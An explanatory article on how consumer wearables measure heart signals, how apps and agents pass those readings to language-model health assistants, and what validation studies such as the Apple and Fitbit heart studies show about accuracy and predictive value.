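# Safety of language-model health advice based on wearable data

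## What wearables measure and how language models receive the readings

Consumer wearables are watches, rings, wristbands and patches that record signals from the body in daily life. Nearly all of them track pulse and movement, and some watches also take an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Since January 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have let people connect these readings to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in words and can often take images, files or signals as input. Google has built a similar assistant into its own health app. A person can now ask a chatbot why their pulse ran high last night and get an answer based on their own readings. The potential audience is large. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT*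 (2026), though most of them presumably haven't connected a wearable.

A sensor in the wearable produces a signal, software reduces the signal to a number, an app chooses which numbers to pass to the language model and in what form, and the model writes a reply. A mistake can enter at any of these stages, and the reply will read just as smoothly wherever it entered.

### Electrical and optical signals

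An ECG records how the voltage between two points on the skin changes over time. Each normal heartbeat leaves the same sequence on the trace: a small bump when the upper chambers activate (the P wave), a sharp spike when the lower chambers activate (the QRS complex), and a broader bump as the lower chambers recover (the T wave). Cardiologists call each view of this activity a lead. A hospital machine uses 10 electrodes on the limbs and chest to produce 12 leads.

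A watch records an ECG with two electrodes. One sits under the case against the wrist, and the wearer touches the other with the opposite hand. *Wearable devices and cardiovascular health* (Hughes, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) likens the result to lead I of a hospital ECG, which measures the voltage between the arms. The wearer has to start each recording, often because of a symptom or an alert, so a watch ECG covers only the moments somebody chose to record. Holter monitors and other continuous recorders run for 24 hours to several weeks.

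A single-lead ECG from a watch can give useful information about heart rhythm because the timing of the beats looks much the same from any angle. It can miss damage to one region of the heart, which may show clearly only in the leads that face that region. A heart attack in the lower wall, for instance, appears most directly in leads that view the heart from below, and lead I, the one the watch records, is not among them.

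Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Cloud Collaborative ECG-Assisted Diagnostic System Leveraging Cross-Lead Knowledge Distillation*, give a rough figure for how much accuracy is lost with one lead instead of 12. They trained a large neural network on 12-lead recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second hospital ECGs, and then used its outputs to train a tiny network that had only one lead. The tiny network kept 92.8% of the large one's macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over the categories. The loss may be larger on a wearable, because the tiny network only had to separate normal from abnormal, and the hospital recordings lacked the motion and muscle noise of a wrist in daily life. The tiny network also had about 124 times fewer parameters than the large one, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the missing leads and how much from the smaller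 size.

Most wearable readings come from light rather than electrodes. In photoplethysmography (PPG), the device shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. That amount varies as the volume of blood under the sensor rises and falls with each pulse. Software reconstructs a pulse wave from the variation, calculates heart rate from the rate of the peaks, and estimates blood oxygen by comparing different wavelengths. PPG detects the pulse when it arrives at the wrist but does not record the electrical event that caused it, so a PPG recording of any length contains no P wave or QRS complex to inspect. An accelerometer alongside the light sensor measures movement along three axes, which software uses to count steps and to correct the pulse signal for motion.

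### From signal to derived metric

People mostly look at derived metrics, which software estimates from these signals, rather than the signals themselves. Some of these estimates are very indirect.

Heart-rate variability is fairly close to the source. One common version, SDNN, is the standard deviation of the intervals between normal beats:

SDNN = √[ Σ (interval − mean interval)² / (N − 1) ]

If ten intervals between heartbeats alternate between 780 and 820 milliseconds, their standard deviation (SDNN) is 21 milliseconds. If the sensor misses one beat, two neighbouring intervals merge into one of 1,600 milliseconds and SDNN jumps to 267. Software therefore discards implausible intervals before it calculates anything, but each maker sets its own criteria for what is implausible, which is one reason two devices on the same person can disagree. Hughes and colleagues report that PPG agrees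 strongly with ECG on the slower components of heart-rate variability but only moderately on the faster ones, and that inconsistent collection and analysis methods still limit its clinical use.

A sleep laboratory identifies sleep stages largely from brain waves. A watch does not record these, so its software infers the stages from movement and pulse. Measuring VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use in hard exercise, normally requires a mask and a treadmill, but a watch estimates it from heart rate and pace. Some devices estimate blood pressure from the shape of the pulse wave or its travel time, after calibration against an ordinary arm cuff. Hughes and colleagues say that clinicians should not yet rely on these readings routinely. They also point out that researchers can easily check heart rate against a reference instrument, but that a reference for sleep quality or activity is harder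 to find.

Composite scores for readiness, recovery or sleep blend several derived metrics using a formula that the maker usually keeps private. A chatbot may never receive these scores. OpenAI warns on its help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, that a sleep score from another app may not transfer, or that the receiving platform may calculate it differently. Someone who asks ChatGPT why last night's score was so low may be asking about a number missing from the model's data.

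### Detection algorithms and language models

Two quite different kinds of software can comment on a heart rhythm, and a single phone screen may show the output of both.

The older kind is a detection algorithm, which usually looks for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Irregular-rhythm alerts use PPG. The software checks the spacing of the pulses and notifies the wearer once the irregularity has lasted for a period set by the designers. *Artificial Intelligence in Wearable ECG and PPG Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* (Taghavi, Alord and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Fitbit algorithm required at least 30 minutes of sustained irregularity, so it missed shorter episodes. A separate algorithm sorts ECG strips, which the wearer records manually, into a few categories, such as normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation.

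Because there are so few possible outputs, researchers can count how often each is right. They report sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. The Apple Heart Study and the Fitbit Heart Study each enrolled more than 400,000 people to test an alert of this kind. Regulators can also approve a narrow, stated use. Apple's watch has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a European CE mark for telling atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm, and Hughes and colleagues list the limits attached to them. Apple does not intend the ECG app for anyone under 22 or recommend it for people with other known rhythm disorders, and tells users to take no clinical action on the result without consulting a professional.

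A language model has no such list of outputs and can produce any sentence in reply to any question about the reading. Suppose a watch labels a strip as atrial fibrillation and the wearer asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot might answer that the strip shows atrial fibrillation, that last night's wine probably set it off, and that a single short episode is nothing to worry about. The first statement relays the output of a cleared algorithm. The model generated the other two itself, and trials of the algorithm provide no evidence about them, yet all three appear in the same paragraph and tone. The watch feature's clearance does not cover the chatbot's commentary. The model also does not receive Apple's conditions of use with the label unless the app's developer included them.

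A monitoring system can use separate models to read the signal and interpret the result. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a dedicated ECG model, ECGFounder, screens each ten-second window and triggers an alert after three positive windows in a row. An optional language model then judges how urgent the alert is. If the alert is wrong, an engineer can at least tell which component made the error.

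### Route one: numbers written into the prompt

The simplest way to give wearable data to a language model is as text. An app computes a few figures from the data and adds them to the user's question. The model receives only this combined text, which is called the prompt.

*Cardia-AI* (Momin and Mansoor, 2025) describes a prototype that passes wearable readings to a language model. The user selects a range of dates, and the app summarises the heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen readings for that period. It adds recent diagnoses and procedures from the medical record and appends all of this to the user's message. A small medical language model then writes the reply. Momin and Mansoor ran the system on simulated watch data and did not assess its accuracy, so the prototype illustrates how readings can reach a model but is not evidence of how well the system works. Because their watch could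 not measure blood pressure, they used a formula to generate plausible values. Once an app has put such values in a prompt, they look the same as measurements.

Su and colleagues take the same approach with an ECG. Their small network produces one number, the probability that the strip is abnormal. The prompt combines that number with the average heart rate, SDNN, and the person's age, gender and medical history, and a language model turns the result into a structured report. The language model does not receive the waveform, so if the small network wrongly flags a normal strip, the language model cannot catch the error and may well write an orderly report about an abnormality that does not exist. By design, the reports also vary with the person's background, so two people with the same "abnormal" result can receive different explanations. A reader could easily mistake a difference that comes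 from their histories for something the ECG showed.

The main reason not to paste in the raw signal is its size. At 250 samples a second, the rate that Su and colleagues use, ten seconds of single-lead ECG is 2,500 numbers and a full day is 21.6 million. Each number takes at least one token, the unit in which models process text, and every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can take at once. In February 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Release notes* a window of one million tokens, in beta, for one of its models. A day of single-lead ECG would need more than twenty times that many.

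The app therefore has to summarise the readings before the user asks a question. Zhu and colleagues' main objection to this approach is that the app computes the same statistics whatever the user asks. An average heart rate is little help to someone who wants to know how often their rhythm was irregular in the past hour.

The following invented week of resting heart rates, in beats per minute, shows how a summary can misrepresent good readings. The watch recorded nothing on Thursday or Friday.

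| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 59 | 58 | – | – | 66 | 67 |

The wearer asks whether their resting heart rate is going up. The app needs a weekly average, and for that it needs a policy on gaps:

| What the app does with the two missing days | Weekly average |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 61.6 |
| Repeats Wednesday's value | 60.6 |
| Draws a straight line from Wednesday to Saturday | 61.7 |
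| Stores them as zero | 44.0 |

The last policy is a serious bug, because a resting heart rate of 44 is low enough to prompt a model to explain the causes of a slow heartbeat. The straight line causes a subtler error. It barely changes the average, but if the app also passes on the daily values, the model receives a steady four-day rise that the wearable never measured.

Under the first policy, which is the most careful, the prompt might give an average heart rate of 62 for this week and 58 for the week before. Both figures are right, and a model could reasonably answer that the rate has risen by four beats per minute. But the averages leave out that the rise is about eight beats, falls entirely on the last two days, and follows a gap in the readings. The data never included the reason for the gap, which matters because a flat battery and two days in bed with a fever leave the same gap but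 call for different answers.

### Route two: an agent that queries the data

In the second route, the readings stay in a database and the model fetches what it needs. Engineers call such a system an agent. The model receives the question and a list of tools, which are small programs it can run. It runs one, receives the result as text, and either answers or runs another. Some agents can also write and run their own code.

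VitalAgent has 29 tools. Thirteen compute features from the raw signal, such as heart rate or a rhythm label, and the rest look up records, retrieve earlier alerts or search medical references. After the tools have run, the system checks that the plan was complete, that each tool succeeded and returned the required fields, and that their results are consistent. If something is missing, it can plan again. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 1,862 questions they wrote over four public datasets, such as "Is there AF right now?", and it beat the systems they compared it with by more than 25 percentage points. This fits the argument that the question should determine the calculation, but the test questions had short, computable answers, unlike the question of whether someone should see a doctor about the result.

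One commercial version comes from HealthEx, a startup that gathers a patient's medical records in one place and offers a connection to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic's directory entry, *HealthEx*, lists tools such as get_vitals, get_lab_results and search_health_data. Anthropic cautions on the same page that it does not control which tools outside developers offer and cannot verify that they will work as intended.

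For the week with the gap, an agent can give a much better answer than the first route allowed. It can request the daily values with their dates, get five rows back, and identify that two days are missing. It can also compare the first three readings (58.3 on average) with the last two (66.5). It can then tell the wearer that the rate was flat until Wednesday and about eight beats higher at the weekend, with no readings in between, and ask whether anything happened on Thursday.

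Whether the wearer gets it depends on the code the model writes. The arithmetic is correct in each of the following cases, but the results differ. Common data-analysis tools skip missing values without warning when they calculate an average, so the agent gets 61.6 again and gives the same bland answer as in the first route. If the program selects the last seven records instead of the last seven days, it includes readings of 58 and 59 from the previous weekend, and the "weekly" average becomes 60.7. A trend line is even easier to get wrong. It rises by 1.7 beats a day when fitted to the dates, but by 2.5 when fitted to the row numbers, which treat Saturday as the day after Wednesday.

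The agent also inherits its tools' errors. In VitalAgent, the raw signal never reaches the language model, an arrangement that Zhu and colleagues recommend for privacy. The model therefore receives a rhythm label from a tool much as it would from a prompt. The consistency check can only catch errors that make tools disagree, so it misses cases where two tools misread the same noisy stretch of signal in the same way.

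### Route three: a picture of the strip

The third route requires no connection. An iPhone can export a watch ECG as a PDF, anyone can photograph a hospital printout, and most chatbots accept both. The software resizes the picture, cuts it into small patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that the model processes alongside the words of the question.

The image contains only a drawing of the ECG trace, without the original samples, and its resolution limits how much detail survives. If a ten-second strip is 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 10 milliseconds. Cardiologists generally count a QRS complex as wide from about 120 milliseconds, so a normal complex of 100 milliseconds and a wide one of 120 differ by only two pixels. Glare, a tilted camera or a crumpled page can easily hide that difference.

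Apple's PDF splits a 30-second ECG recording into three rows, all from the same lead, whereas separate rows on a hospital ECG usually show different leads. A model whose training images came mostly from hospitals could therefore mistake three stretches of time for three views of the heart.

Apple prints the watch's classification and the average heart rate above the ECG trace, and a model can read this text far more easily than it can measure the waveform. Its reply may then restate the watch's classification but look like an independent reading of the trace. Anyone testing how well a model interprets the trace has to cover the header first, because otherwise the test will mostly measure how well the model reads text.

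### Route four: a signal encoder

In the fourth route, a neural network called an encoder converts the waveform's samples into vectors for the language model. Further training, typically on many ECGs paired with their written reports, aligns these vectors with the ones the model uses for words, so that it can process a stretch of signal as if it were part of a sentence. Su and colleagues name several research systems of this general type, including ECG-LM and ECG-Chat, and observe that such work has mostly dealt with curated datasets and offline diagnosis.

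This is the only one of the four routes in which the shape of the wave can influence the answer without first being turned into a label or a drawing. It still compresses the signal heavily. The 12-lead network that Su and colleagues trained reduces 30,000 samples to a vector of 256 numbers. That network feeds a classifier rather than a language model, but its early stages are similar. Training determines what the vector keeps, so a feature that never helped the network match its training labels may be missing from it entirely.

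Some of the information is lost earlier, during cleaning. Su and colleagues filter out very slow and very fast components of the signal, but they do not scale every recording to the same height, because absolute height matters for recognising thickened heart muscle and some changes after the QRS complex. The usual scaling would remove that evidence before the encoder received the recording, and readers of the finished report would have no way to tell.

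For wearables, the larger worry is probably a mismatch between the training data and the readings. Most strong ECG networks learned from 12-lead hospital recordings, and their performance often falls markedly when they get only one lead. Users also can't check the vectors the way they can check an average against their own app or compare a PDF with the reply, because no one can interpret 256 numbers by reading them. And a language model can write a fluent ECG report from its general knowledge of such reports, so fluency is not evidence that it relied much on the vectors.

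### Products on the market in late 2026

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a waiting list on 7 January 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*). It began as a separate space inside ChatGPT, but more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside that space. OpenAI therefore let the chatbot use connected data in any conversation when it released ChatGPT Health across the US on 23 July. By late November, people could connect Apple Health (the iPhone's store of health readings), its Android counterpart Health Connect, records from US hospital systems, and accounts with two health companies, One Medical and Function Health. Readings from an Oura ring or a Garmin watch arrive indirectly, through the data the maker's app shares with the phone.

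OpenAI says Health is meant to help people understand their information and follow changes over time. It says Health should support medical care, not replace it, and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Two changes since July affect how readings reach the model. At launch, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected data. The default is now a setting called "Allow low-risk actions", which appears to remove that prompt for routine reading of data. ChatGPT can also send updates unasked when it detects a new trend, so the wearer of the watch in the example might hear about their heart rate without asking. The help page lists the sources that connect but does not explain how the system arranges readings for the model, so users cannot tell from it how ChatGPT would treat two missing days. OpenAI acknowledges that records can be out of date, and gives the example of a medication that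 stays on the list after the person has stopped taking it.

Claude gained its health connections in the same month. Anthropic offers them to US subscribers on its Pro and Max plans, and they cover Apple Health, Health Connect, HealthEx and Function Health. Anthropic says it aims to make conversations with doctors more productive and to keep users informed about their health. The functions it advertises go a little further and include detecting patterns across fitness and health metrics. In Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026), an Anthropic product lead gives "How has this number changed over time?" as a typical question, which the week with the gap makes awkward to answer.

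Google's assistant, the Health Coach, is built with its Gemini models and included in a Google Health Premium subscription. It is part of the Google Health app, which replaced the Fitbit app in 2026. Google's *FAQs on privacy* list steps, heart rate and sleep stages among the app's data, and Google also accepts readings from Apple, Garmin, Samsung, Whoop and Oura devices. Google describes the coach in terms of fitness more than medicine, saying it offers personal plans, daily feedback and help connecting the data with daily life. Oura, which makes a sensor ring, has a comparable chat assistant called Oura Advisor in its own app. Oura Advisor has access to the ring's proprietary scores.

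In *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, the journalist Bhatia (2026) asked Google's coach to compare a month of sleep on workout days and rest days. It reported slightly better sleep on rest days, which Bhatia found interesting, though the difference was small. Bhatia had also once asked whether it was fine to take two supplements together before bed. Almost every evening afterwards, the coach asked about a supplement routine that didn't exist. Bhatia could find no screen that showed what the coach had stored and no way to delete it. A colleague and several Reddit users described the same behaviour. Errors can therefore come from old conversations even when the sensors work well, and the coach kept using this false information alongside heart rate and sleep stages.

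## What a wearable reading can and cannot show about disease

Even a flawless language model would answer some health questions wrongly, because the readings it receives contain errors. An accurate reading can also mislead. When a condition is rare, most alarms from a good test are false, and a device that checks its wearer day and night for years has many chances to make a rare error.

### Movement, poor contact and skin tone

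An optical sensor has to detect a small pulsing change in the light returning from the skin. A loose strap or swinging arm also changes that light, for reasons unrelated to the heartbeat. According to a 2026 review, *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, the average error in heart rate and blood oxygen is generally below 10% at rest or in steady exercise. Accuracy falls when the wearer speeds up or slows down, partly because the pulse at the wrist lags behind the heart. Tattoos and hair also interfere with the reading.

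Movement also distorts a watch ECG. The noise it creates usually overlaps in frequency with the heart's signal, so it is hard to filter out the noise without damaging the signal (Dave, Dave and Moussa, 2026, *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*).

Skin tone can affect wearable readings because melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs some colours of light more than others. Most wearables measure heart rate with green light. Darker skin can reflect less of it, which weakens the pulse signal relative to the noise, and the 2026 review links this to heart rate readings that are too low. To measure blood oxygen, the device compares red light with infrared. Melanin can skew that comparison and make oxygen look higher than it is. This is probably the more dangerous error, because it can hide a low level from someone who needs care.

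Researchers understand the mechanism better than the size of its effect on current devices. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* (2023) points out that the Fitbit Heart Study team compared its results by age but not by race.

### Unreadable strips and missing hours

A watch ECG can fail to give a usable result, and the published accuracy depends heavily on how researchers handle those recordings. A 2025 systematic review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes*, describes a study by Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues in patients due for cardioversion, a procedure that restores a normal heart rhythm. The Apple Watch could not classify 27.9% of their first recordings. Sensitivity was 94.6% and specificity 100% when the researchers let patients try again, but the figures fell to 66.2% and 73.4% when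 they counted the unclassifiable recordings as errors.

The high figures apply best to someone who can sit down and repeat the recording. Someone whose palpitations last two minutes may get only one attempt, so the low figures are more realistic for them. Hughes and colleagues report that Apple's conditions of use also rule out detecting atrial fibrillation at heart rates between 100 and 150 beats per minute, a range the condition often produces.

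Some optical readings also cannot be classified. In *Accuracy of a Standalone Atrial Fibrillation Detection Algorithm* (2023), researchers took 719 one-minute Fitbit readings from 73 patients admitted with atrial fibrillation. The software could not classify 182 readings, about a quarter, though combining several readings cut the unusable share to 5%.

Wearables record nothing when people take them off to charge them or to shower, but large gaps also occur while people are wearing them. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the Fitbit Heart Study, whose participants typically wore their device for 23 hours a day. During the week in which the researchers checked the device against an ECG patch, it produced a median of only eight analysable hours a day, mostly during sleep, because the algorithm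 skips periods of movement. Among participants whose patch recorded atrial fibrillation, 22% had it only while awake. An app that reports no irregular rhythm for the day may therefore have analysed only about a third of it and missed atrial fibrillation that occurred in the remaining hours.

### Validation of VO2 max and heart-rate variability

A watch's estimate of VO2 max can be far from the true value. In *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*, Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026) had 40 healthy adults in Dublin run to exhaustion on a treadmill while a machine measured the oxygen they used. They then gave each person a watch. The final sample was 35, because four people didn't wear the watch or exercise enough to get an estimate within a week, and one hadn't reached a true maximum on the treadmill.

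The watch's average was 45.3 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute, against 51.5 on the treadmill. Lambe and colleagues' limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between the two methods, ran from 18.2 too low to 5.7 too high for the watch. For someone like these participants, a watch reading of 40 could mean a true value anywhere from about 34 to 58. The watch put only 5 of the 35 participants in the right percentile band for fitness and 18 at least two bands away.

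The software has to extrapolate fitness from heart rate during ordinary outdoor exercise. Heat, a hill or a cup of coffee can raise the heart rate, which may lead the software to underestimate fitness. ChatGPT relied on this estimate when it gave a Washington Post columnist's heart health a failing grade.

The Dublin figures may not apply to other people. The participants were 23 years old on average and mostly very fit, and none had either of the two darkest skin types on the standard six-point scale. Among the ten less fit participants, the watch underestimated VO2 max by only 2.4 on average. Lambe and colleagues also note that older methods of estimating VO2 max from moderate exercise have limits of roughly 11 in either direction, which isn't much better than the watch. Those methods are useful in clinics because they track change reliably, and nobody has independently tested whether the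 watch does that.

Wearables measure heart-rate variability more accurately, at least overnight. Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, had 13 healthy adults sleep at home wearing an ECG chest strap and several wearables, for 536 nights in all. The average error for heart-rate variability ranged from 6% for the Oura Gen 4 ring to 16% for a Polar watch. For resting heart rate, it was 3% or less on every device they could compare.

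Agreement weakened when the researchers compared each night's variability with the same person's baseline, as wearers usually do. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it fell from 0.99 to 0.91 for the Oura Gen 4 and from 0.87 to 0.77 for a Garmin watch.

Short daytime measurements can be far worse. Casanova-Lizón, Sarabia and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse vs. R-R Interval*, tested a Garmin watch against an ECG in 23 healthy adults who sat or lay still and breathed in time with a metronome, conditions that are rarely easier for a sensor. The watch's heart rate readings closely matched the ECG, but for heart rate variability in the seated position, the limits of agreement ran from 41% too low to 118% too high, so a true value of 40 milliseconds could appear as anything from about 24 to 87.

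Better hardware would not remove all of this error. The time a pulse takes to reach the wrist varies a little, so the intervals between pulses differ from the intervals between heartbeats. Repeat readings from the watch agreed well, and Casanova-Lizón and colleagues accept the watch for following trends in one person but not as a replacement for an ECG. Missed beats can add to the error. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, a 2026 review of reviews, includes a finding that the Apple Watch missed about 10% of beats in variability recordings.

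Switching devices can change a reading even when nothing about the wearer has changed. According to Dial and colleagues, Oura and Garmin average the whole night, Polar averages the first four hours of sleep, and Whoop gives most weight to the last stretch of deep sleep. Staying with one brand does not guarantee comparable readings either. *A Validation of Six Wearable Devices* (2022), which tested an earlier generation of devices, used a Garmin figure from a three-minute test while the wearer was awake.

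The formulas differ too. All the devices that Dial and colleagues tested report rMSSD, based on the differences between successive intervals, whereas Apple's Health platform has traditionally stored SDNN. The ten alternating intervals in the earlier example have an SDNN of 21 milliseconds but an rMSSD of 40. Someone who switches from an Apple Watch to an Oura ring could therefore see their reported variability nearly double, and a model that treats the two sets of numbers as one series could wrongly describe the increase as a marked recovery.

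### From an accurate test to the probability of disease

Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate a test is in people already known to have or not have a condition. A wearer who gets an alert wants to know how likely they are to have the condition. That probability, called the positive predictive value, also depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition.

Take a test with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and give it to 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the condition. Of the 100 people with it, the test flags 95. Of the 9,900 without it, the test wrongly flags 2%, or 198. That makes 293 alarms, of which 95 are true, so the predictive value is about 32%. In general:

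PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same test gives very different results at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | People with the condition | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 190 | 71% |

The number of false alarms barely moves, because nearly everyone is healthy in all three rows. The number of true alarms rises fiftyfold.

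Odds make this easier to apply to one person. An alert from this test multiplies the odds of having the condition by 47.5, which is the sensitivity (0.95) divided by the false-alarm rate (0.02). At 1% prevalence, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 2. Age, symptoms and medical history all change the starting odds, so the same alert can be a probable false alarm for a healthy 25-year-old and a probable true positive for a breathless 75-year-old. A doctor or chatbot interpreting the alert without those facts has to guess the starting odds.

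Results in practice can be as poor as those in the top row of the table. Dave and colleagues cite a handheld ECG screening trial in which the predictive value of the automated notifications was as low as 5% before clinicians checked them, even though the device had regulatory clearance with a sensitivity of 98%.

A clear result also needs careful interpretation. In the 1% example, the test clears 9,707 people and misses only five, but a clear result is reassuring mainly because the condition is rare. It means little when the sensor is poor at detecting the disease. Dave and colleagues describe a study of patients with unstable coronary disease in which a single ECG lead failed to detect 42% of the episodes of reduced blood flow to the heart. A normal ECG from a watch should therefore not reassure someone with chest pain.

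### Many metrics and many days

Laboratories often set a "normal" range to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so 5% of healthy people fall outside it by design. If an app checked 20 independent metrics against ranges of this kind, only about 36% of healthy people would be normal on all of them (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The other 64% would have at least one out-of-range reading that they could ask a chatbot about.

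Real wearable metrics overlap. A bad night can raise resting heart rate and lower heart-rate variability, which also lowers a recovery score that includes both. Because of this overlap, fewer healthy people will have an abnormal reading than the 64% expected if the metrics were independent, but those who do will tend to have several at once. A reader could easily mistake three bad numbers from the same pulse signal on the same night for three separate pieces of evidence.

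Checking one metric repeatedly has a similar effect. If a test with 98% specificity runs once a week and its errors fall at random, 65% of healthy people will get at least one false alarm within a year. Something like this happened in Japan, where 3,820 older adults with hypertension used a home ECG monitor for three months. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* (2026) reports that 1,700 of them got at least one notice of possible atrial fibrillation, which physicians who read the recordings confirmed in 220. About 41% of the people without confirmed atrial fibrillation had received a notice.

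Designers of watch alerts guard against this by waiting for the irregularity to persist. Apple's algorithm alerts the wearer only after at least five of six one-minute readings within 48 hours are irregular, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* (2024). If each reading had an independent 5% chance of being falsely irregular, a given set of six would trigger a false alert about twice in a million times. The true rate is higher, because a person with harmless extra beats may produce one irregular reading after another. Fitbit's 30-minute minimum comes from requiring 11 consecutive irregular five-minute windows, each overlapping half of the one before. Both rules reduce false alarms but miss short episodes. No such rule applies when a user asks a model a question such as "is anything unusual in my data?", and the model may search every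 metric on every date.

### The Apple and Fitbit heart studies

Apple and Fitbit each funded a very large test of their irregular-pulse alerts. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues ran Apple's, reported in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (2019), and Lubitz and colleagues ran Fitbit's in 2020. In both studies, people who reported no history of atrial fibrillation enrolled through an app and wore their own device. Anyone who got an alert could consult a study doctor remotely, after which the researchers mailed them an ECG patch to wear for up to a week.

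| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| Participants who got an alert | 2,161 (0.52%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Usable ECG patches | 450 | 1,057 |
| Typical delay from alert to patch | 13 days | 19 days |
| Atrial fibrillation at any time on the patch | 34% | 32% |
| Atrial fibrillation during a new alert | 84% | 98% |

In both studies, most people who got an alert did not complete the follow-up. In Apple's, 945 of the 2,161 attended the first consultation and the researchers mailed 658 patches, according to Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019). The study did find some people who needed urgent care. The researchers urgently contacted 20 participants, 18 of whom had atrial fibrillation with a heart rate above 200 beats per minute, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

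The last two rows of the table differ so much because they measure different things. The 98% is the share of new Fitbit alerts during which the patch also showed atrial fibrillation (221 of 225 people). The 32% is the share of people with an earlier alert whose patch showed it at any point in a week of monitoring that began about 19 days after the alert. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, as Stanford Medicine's *Apple Heart Study demonstrates ability of wearable technology* (2019) explains, so a later patch can miss it.

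Suppose every alert were correct, and everyone who got one had episodes at random, about once every three weeks. A seven-day patch worn later would catch an episode in only 28% of them. A perfect alert could therefore produce a result as low as 32%. An alert that was wrong two times in three could produce the same result if everyone who truly had the condition had an episode every week, so the patch cannot distinguish between the two cases.

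Checking the ECG during an alert tests the alert's accuracy more directly, but the 225 people were an unusual group who had already had one alert and then had another within a week. About a third of all the patch wearers had atrial fibrillation, far more than in the general public. Predictive value rises with prevalence, so the 98% does not apply directly to a first alert.

Lubitz and colleagues also calculated a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 98.4% for the patch week, but those figures don't apply to wearers in general either. If a random 1.6% of healthy wearers got a false alert each week, about a quarter would have had at least one over the four months of the study. Only 1% of participants had any alert, so the patch wearers were evidently more prone to false alarms than most participants.

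Neither team sent patches to people without an alert, so the studies cannot show how many cases the watches missed. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.8%. But sensitivity ranged from 66% for Fitbit to 99% for Amazfit, so the average does not describe any particular watch.

### Hypertension notifications

Apple's hypertension feature, which the FDA cleared in September 2025, looks for signs of high blood pressure without measuring it or giving the wearer a blood pressure figure. The watch takes a 60-second optical sample about every two hours while the wearer sits still. Software scores each sample, averages the waking scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold.

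Apple (2025) tested the feature on adults with no diagnosis of hypertension, who wore the watch and measured their blood pressure with a cuff twice a day for 30 days. Of 2,229 participants, 1,863 provided enough data. The watch alerted 241 of the 585 who had hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%, and did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 without it, a specificity of 92.3%. It detected 53.7% of the more severe (stage 2) cases. Of the 99 false alerts, 53 went to people whose blood pressure was elevated but below the threshold for hypertension, and Apple argues that they may also benefit from a warning.

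In that sample, 71% of alerts were correct. But Apple had deliberately recruited some people at higher risk, and 31% of those analysed had hypertension. Researchers led by the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania applied Apple's error rates to a national survey of US adults. The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) gives these probabilities of hypertension:

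| Group | Before any result | After an alert | With no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

Apple's overall sensitivity and specificity give almost exactly these figures. But Apple found that the feature caught more cases and raised more false alarms in older people, so the true values for each age group probably differ somewhat. The last column is more worrying, because a person over 60 who never gets an alert still has about a one in three chance of hypertension and might skip the cuff measurement that would find it.

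Apple reports no clinically meaningful difference by skin tone after adjusting for age, weight and other factors, but its participant table leaves some doubt. People with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1% of those enrolled but 12.2% of those analysed, which implies that about a third of them are missing from the analysis, compared with roughly 14% of the others. Apple doesn't break down the reasons, and the table has at least one mistake, since its percentages imply that the analysed group included more women than the whole study.

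These figures may already be out of date. In August, Christoffel (2026) reported in *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better* that new software might improve the notifications. Google's own method detected 65.8% of hypertension cases without a cuff, according to Koumpouras (2026) in *Η AI της Google απογειώνει τα smartwatches*. That is well above Apple's 41.2%, but sensitivity alone cannot show how far to trust an alert, because a watch that alerted everyone, including people without hypertension, would detect 100% of cases.

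## How accurately language models read ECGs

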